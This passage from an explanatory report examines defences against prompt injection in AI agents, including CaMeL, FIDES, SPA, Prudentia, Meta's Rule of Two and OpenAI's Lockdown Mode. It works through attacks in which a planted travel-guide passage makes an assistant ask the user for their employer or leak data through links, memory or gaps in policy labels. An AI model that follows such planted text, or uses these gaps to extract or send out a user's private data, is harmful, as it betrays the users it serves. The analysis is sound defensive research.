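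Developers largely accept the criticism. Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues in the Opus 5 card, warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", and says it is investing in adaptive tests. OpenAI has responded by making the attacker part of training, with GPT-Red. However, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI reported only on known attacks against connected services in its GPT-5.5 system card. In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

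### Whether any benchmark tests questions to the user

No standard benchmark appears to measure whether a hijacked assistant can get information out of its user. Two influential benchmarks from 2024, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, concentrate on what an agent does with its tools. AgentDojo simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel service and a bank, and InjecAgent sorts attacks by the kind of harm they do. Dziemian and colleagues compare their competition with these and six other benchmarks on whether each covers indirect injection, concealment, various kinds of agent and regular updates, but not on whether it covers eliciting information. Their competition gave the agent a single turn, so it couldn't ask a question and use the answer later.

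The VortexPIA tests measured whether models ask for personal details, but no real users were there to answer, and the tests aren't a standard benchmark that developers report results on.

The usual scoring method can count elicitation as resistance. In the AgentDojo tests by He and colleagues, a run ends when the agent stops calling tools, whether it has finished the task or wants to ask the user something. The attack counts as successful only if the agent has completed the attacker's task by then, normally through a tool call. These tests would therefore record resistance if a trip planner read the planted guide and then asked the user who they work for.

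## What can the system around the model guarantee?

Even the most resistant models sometimes follow instructions in planted text, and an attacker can keep trying until something works. Some engineers therefore assume that the model will follow them, and they limit what it can do when that happens. Ordinary software around the model enforces these limits and applies the same rules however the attacker words the text.

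The system around the model can give a guarantee, which training can't. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states the usual form of this guarantee, which is that untrusted text can't influence a consequential action if the data carries the right labels and the policies are correct. An action here nearly always means a tool call. Asking the user a question doesn't count as an action, so a system can meet this guarantee and still let an attacker learn the user's address through conversation.

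### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the assistant's work between two language models so that the one making the decisions never reads a stranger's text. Simon Willison had proposed this division in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues added a record of where each piece of data came from and where it may go, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of CaMeL.

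Suppose the user asks the trip planner to find the cheapest hotel in the Lisbon guide and email the details to their sister. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A privileged model reads the request, but not the guide, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program opens the guide, extracts the hotels and prices, picks the cheapest, and emails it to the sister.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and calls the tools.
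3. When the program needs something from the guide, a quarantined model reads the text and returns the names and prices. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores each answer with tags that record its source and who may receive it.
5. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against that tool's policy. The policy for email might require that the recipient's address come from the user.

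The planted passage can fool the quarantined model, but it can't add a step to the program. No step searches the mailbox, so the delivery receipt with the user's home address stays unread. The attacker can only change a value, for example by inventing a very cheap hotel that the sister then hears about.

If the user also wants the planner to email the hotel, the address has to come from the guide. The policy must then block the email, refer it to the user or allow it. If the email is allowed, the guide's owner may receive the user's name and travel dates, but not the name of the user's employer, because nothing in the program looks that up.

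According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo and completes a comparable share of ordinary tasks. But Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in completed tasks at up to 30%, citing the papers on CaMeL and a similar system, FIDES.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the attacker plants false data rather than instructions. These attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL's normal mode and never against its strict mode. Every other defence in the test let through between 22.2% and 50% of them.

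The strict mode also tracks implicit flows, in which a value affects what the program does next without being copied anywhere. ZombieAgent leaked secrets through such a flow, because the attacker could read them by seeing which addresses ChatGPT opened.

The 0% figure depends on someone writing complete policies, which the same paper says is much harder outside a laboratory. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that even restricted Python has features, such as error handling, that make a program's information flows hard to check in advance, and it recommends a purpose-built language.

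According to Kolluri and colleagues, who use the same threat model, CaMeL trusts the user, the planning model and the tools, and treats only outside data as hostile. Malicious instructions in the user's own prompt, the system prompt or a tool's description are out of scope. CaMeL's guarantee would therefore not cover the Reprompt attack, which delivered its first instruction as if the user had typed it.

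### FIDES

CaMeL's planner can't change its plan after seeing what a web page contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the planner choose each step as it goes and relies on two labels to keep it safe. One label records whether data is trusted, and the other lists the people allowed to read it.

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES replaces it with the name of a variable. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. It can also read the contents, but FIDES then treats everything the planner does afterward as influenced by untrusted text and blocks many tools.

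The planner can also have a quarantined model read the variable and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among eight neighbourhoods carries at most three. The guide's owner can make the answer false but cannot fit an instruction into it, so a policy may let the planner act on it.

FIDES has two basic rules for tool calls. The trusted-action rule allows a call only if no untrusted text influenced it, and the permitted-flow rule allows a call to send data only to people on that data's list of readers. Enforcing only the first rule gives a form of robust declassification, since any release of secrets must then start from a trusted decision.

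In AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o without these checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with the checks on. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
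| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

FIDES reduces the number of tasks lost to the security checks everywhere except in travel. The travel policies let many tools run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no secret reaches the wrong person, so the checks hardly affected the ordinary agent. FIDES lost travel tasks because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model, it completed 68% of them. Costa and colleagues found that 90% of the travel tasks could follow a fixed series of tool calls if an isolated model did the reading.

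The count of zero successful attacks has two weaknesses. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real deployer wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. They also excluded some attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful, including "text-to-text" attacks, which change what the agent writes without changing its tool calls or breaking a secrecy rule. That was reasonable for a test of tool calls, but a planted question to the user is a text-to-text attack.

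FIDES's secrecy guarantee is also limited to data that the agent passes along directly. It doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the order or timing of tool calls, or from the size of network packets. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but thought it would in effect prevent the agent from doing anything outsiders could see once it had read a secret.

### What the 2026 designs add

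Later designs mostly try to extend the protection to new situations or recover some of the lost usefulness. *SPA* extends it to assistants that keep results from one request to the next. Its planner writes a complete plan once, and the software checks the whole plan before running any of it. If the plan fails the check, the request fails. The planner can't revise the plan, because an attacker could steer the revisions.

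SPA stores earlier results with their labels and shows later planners only a description, such as the fact that an invoice exists. A planted instruction in the invoice therefore never reaches the planner, even weeks later. Attacks succeeded in none of the AgentDojo trials and in 0.2% of trials in a version of AgentDojo with several linked requests. But turning on the label checks cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53% to 29%, and from 62.5% to 35.3% with linked requests. The trust rule forbids much everyday work, such as paying the amount someone else wrote on an invoice.

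Kolluri and colleagues think such comparisons are unfair to the secure designs. An ordinary agent that asks permission before every important action also needs a lot of help, and a simple completion rate doesn't show this. They measured what share of AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish without asking for approval, using the model o3-mini. The ordinary agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, 59.1%. Prudentia's planner knows the policies, so it can look for a way to do the task that complies with them.

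Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted data. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a user who vouches for the Lisbon guide also vouches for the passage they can't see, and the planner may then follow its instructions without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues report that no attack succeeded, but they assumed a person would catch any malicious request that came up for approval.

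*APPA* (2026) describes software that looks for a permitted way to continue a task when a rule blocks an action. The software completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected trials. For teams of agents, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for agents with a stronger, computer-checked proof, whose guarantee also covers implicit flows. Because language models are random, the guarantee is about the probabilities of what an outsider sees. It does not cover anything the outsider could learn from whether the program finishes.

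Even with these measures, an agent that has read one secret has to treat everything it writes afterwards as secret, and the label spreads to any agent it talks to. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" without using a language model. Connecting the agents more directly, giving only a few of them sensitive tools, and using more agents all reduced it, though with more agents the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped the spread, so they concluded that such systems need ways to declassify data. Their simulation didn't include declassification, so it can't show how much usefulness that would restore.

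### A question planted in a summary

Suppose the trip planner runs on CaMeL, and the user asks it to summarise the guide's advice on where to stay. The quarantined model reads the guide, follows the planted passage, and ends its summary by asking who the user works for, since some hotels offer company rates. The interpreter tags the summary as untrusted. But the user is allowed to read everything in it, so no secrecy rule stops the program from showing them the summary, including the question.

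The other designs don't reliably stop it either. FIDES treats replies to the user as harmless by default, although a deployer can have it check them. SPA's goals for output to the user cover secrecy but not whether a stranger influenced the text. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a system that checks the agent's tool calls and also checks its final response for improper disclosures, but a question discloses nothing. The system also uses a language model to look for instructions to the agent in what the agent reads. That might catch the planted passage, but like ordinary detectors, it relies on recognising an attack by its wording.

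A deployer could forbid untrusted text in replies, but then the planner couldn't summarise any web page. An app could instead display that text in a marked box, so the user can see that the question came from the guide. There seems to be no published test of whether people would then be more careful.

Suppose the user answers that they work for Tesco and would like the company rate. CaMeL, FIDES and SPA all treat what the user types as trusted, so the privileged model writes a new program to act on the answer, even though a stranger's question prompted it. That program may well send the employer's name to every hotel in the guide, including one that the guide's owner made up. If the policy allows email only to recipients the user has approved, the interpreter will at least stop and ask. If the policy accepts addresses from web pages, the attack succeeds without violating it.

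The default labels in FIDES leave another gap. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trusted and public, and anyone may receive public data. In the version Kolluri and colleagues describe, a tool that sends data needs to satisfy only one of the two basic rules. An agent that had read nothing secret could therefore open the guide, ask the planted question and send the user's typed answer to the guide's owner under the permitted-flow rule. This follows from the published rules, though neither paper tests it. A deployer can close the gap by labelling the user's messages as private, but the planner would then need approval to give a hotel the guest's name.

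The attacker could also put a link in the summary. A link that the guide's owner wrote beforehand contains none of the user's secrets, because the owner didn't know them. But if the user clicks it, the owner can use the linked website to ask who the user's employer is, and the rules around the assistant don't apply there.

A model needs both the user's data and the planted text to build a link that contains the data. CaMeL usually keeps the two apart. But the quarantined model receives both if the program asks it which neighbourhood would suit someone with the user's job, and the summary could then contain a link with the job in it. If the user clicks the link, the user's browser sends the request, so a check on tool calls misses it. The system therefore has to check the final answer too, and in the data-injection study the researchers extended CaMeL's policies to do so.

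### Simpler restrictions

CaMeL and FIDES require a deployer to rebuild the assistant. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that a deployer can apply to an existing one. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in a session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems
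- it can change something or communicate with the outside

This is close to avoiding the lethal trifecta, except that the third property also covers actions such as deleting a file. Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that reads the web and has the user's private details, so Meta restricts the third property. The user confirms every reservation or payment, and the assistant may open only web addresses that trusted sources returned, not ones it has written itself.

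Meta's other examples include a research assistant that reads the web and can send data to any site, so Meta limits its access to private information "beyond the initial prompt". As with the trifecta, a deployer can miscount by overlooking what the assistant can ask its user for or what it remembers from an earlier session.

Vendors have concentrated on the channels through which data can leave. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on the web addresses that ChatGPT opens automatically. A separate crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations, collects addresses from the public web. If an address is in that collection, ChatGPT can open it without asking the user, because it probably doesn't contain a particular user's secrets. Otherwise, ChatGPT has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the address may include information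 from the conversation.

OpenAI preferred this to a list of trusted sites because many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere. But this approach could considerably hamper a trip planner, because the address of a hotel search often includes the dates and number of guests, and the crawler is unlikely to have seen that combination.

Even with the check, an attacker can learn something from which public address the agent opens. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing repeated visits to the same address in a session, which would slow such a leak but not end it. The post also warns that the check protects only products whose developers use it. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says the check covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, and page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's browser, Atlas.

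Remote images and link previews need controls of their own. Willison (2023) thought OpenAI's first fix for images was a bit weird, because ChatGPT checked whether each outside image was safe instead of blocking them all. Willison (2024) described a similar leak in chat services such as Slack, which open any posted link to show a preview. A hijacked chatbot can leak data by posting a link that contains it, even if nobody clicks the link. The chatbot's developer can switch off previews for its messages, and users lose very little.

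Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, closes many of the routes an attacker could use to get a user's data out. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). When it is on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting also turns off Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads, and limits images. Someone planning a trip to Lisbon could read about the city but not check tonight's hotel prices or book a room. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting.

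According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page, planted text can still reach ChatGPT through a stored page or an uploaded file and affect its answers. The setting doesn't affect memory, and a user can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. An instruction saved to memory while it is on might therefore take effect in a later chat where it is off. In managed workspaces, the setting doesn't automatically disable connected apps. OpenAI doesn't promise that Lockdown Mode prevents all data leaks.

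Limits on memory address that delayed attack. An assistant could save a memory only when the user asks, or treat saved text as untrusted when loading it again. SPA takes the second approach by keeping the text's original labels. With its label checks on, SPA retrieved an available earlier result in 89.9% of the cases that needed one, compared with 95.4% with the checks off. OpenAI's narrower limit on using memory alongside connected services didn't stop ZombieAgent.

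| Restriction | Does it stop obtaining? | Does it stop leaking? | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of Two | From mail and files, if the agent gives up private data | Yes, if the agent gives up outside communication | A whole capability, or supervision |
| OpenAI's link check | No | Data written into addresses that the agent opens | Warnings about new or personalised addresses |
| Blocking remote images and previews | No | Only by those two routes | Fewer pictures |
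| Lockdown Mode | Only from apps it blocks | By most routes | No live browsing, bookings or Deep Research |
| Limits on writing to memory | In later conversations | No | Having to repeat preferences |
| Confirmation before sending | No | If the user spots the problem | Interruptions |

None of these restrictions prevents the assistant from asking the user a question.

### Relying on confirmation

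Almost every design leaves the decision to the user when its rules can't settle a case. Meta requires approval when an agent needs all three properties, CaMeL-style policies can refer a doubtful email to the user, and OpenAI shows a warning. This is sensible in principle because the user often knows things that no policy contains, such as whether they have heard of the hotel. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia partly for this reason. Whether to release private data depends on the situation, so they preferred to ask the user about each transfer.

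Users can face too many approval requests. In tests on a simulated version of the software site GitLab, an ordinary agent needed about three approvals to post a comment or vote for a post. Kolluri and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", in which people stop reading security prompts and approve them out of habit, citing studies from 2011 and 2016. OpenAI says that frequent false alarms can train people to click through them, and Meta lists blind confirmation among the ways its rule can fail.

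These warnings aren't based on measurements. Kolluri and colleagues counted how often an agent would have to ask the user, and assumed the user would answer correctly. The closest evidence from people using chatbots is the trial by Zhan and colleagues, in which participants mostly kept answering even when a bot's constant requests made them uncomfortable. The comparison is loose because they were answering questions rather than approving transfers, but the trial doesn't suggest that people become more likely to refuse when a machine keeps asking.

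Users also have little reason to read approval requests carefully when almost all of them are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, someone who approves everything without looking is right 99.9% of the time, and each harmless request makes looking seem less worthwhile. If the software could settle 980 of those requests and leave the malicious one among the remaining 20, the user would have much better reason to pay attention. Prudentia goes part of the way. With o4-mini, it needed about 19 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with about 37 for FIDES, and it completed nearly as many tasks as FIDES did.

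The prompt also has to show what the user needs to decide. Planted text can't suppress Prudentia's prompts, because fixed rules trigger them, but Kolluri and colleagues note that an attacker might still manipulate what a prompt displays. They suggest showing the labels and the source of the data. For the trip planner, that would mean naming the recipient, stating that its address came from the Lisbon guide, and showing the word "Tesco". Even then, a user who has just asked for a company rate would probably approve.

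### When the deployer is the attacker

These guarantees all hold only if whoever writes the rules is honest. In SPA, the deployer sets the labels and each tool's policy, and FIDES treats the system prompt as trusted. A dishonest company can label its own server as a permitted recipient.

The system can protect users better when the attacker doesn't run the platform, as with custom chatbots. The platform can treat the chatbot's creator as an outsider. It would label the user's messages as private, ignore any policy the creator writes, and ask the user before sending anything to the creator's server. The chatbot could still ask prying questions, but the answers would stay with the platform. This would require the platform to treat the creator's system prompt as untrusted, which the published designs don't do.

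Vetting can catch some dishonest deployers before they reach users. OpenAI advises the managers of workplace accounts to allow only apps they trust in Lockdown Mode, and to be wary of any action whose effects an outsider might see. A chatbot store could also hold test conversations and look for questions unrelated to the bot's stated purpose. But a bot that asks such questions of only one user in 100 would pass 50 independent test conversations about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). The creator could also change the instructions after the review, so the store would need to repeat its tests.

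When a company runs its own assistant, there is no platform between it and the user, but the law can still apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets companies collect personal data only for stated purposes, and only as much as those purposes require. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers about what it does with their data. A regulator can demand the system prompt and the server's records, which users and outside researchers can't see. But it has to suspect something first, and by then the company already has the data. If the assistant is a free chatbot with an anonymous creator, there may also be no company to pursue.
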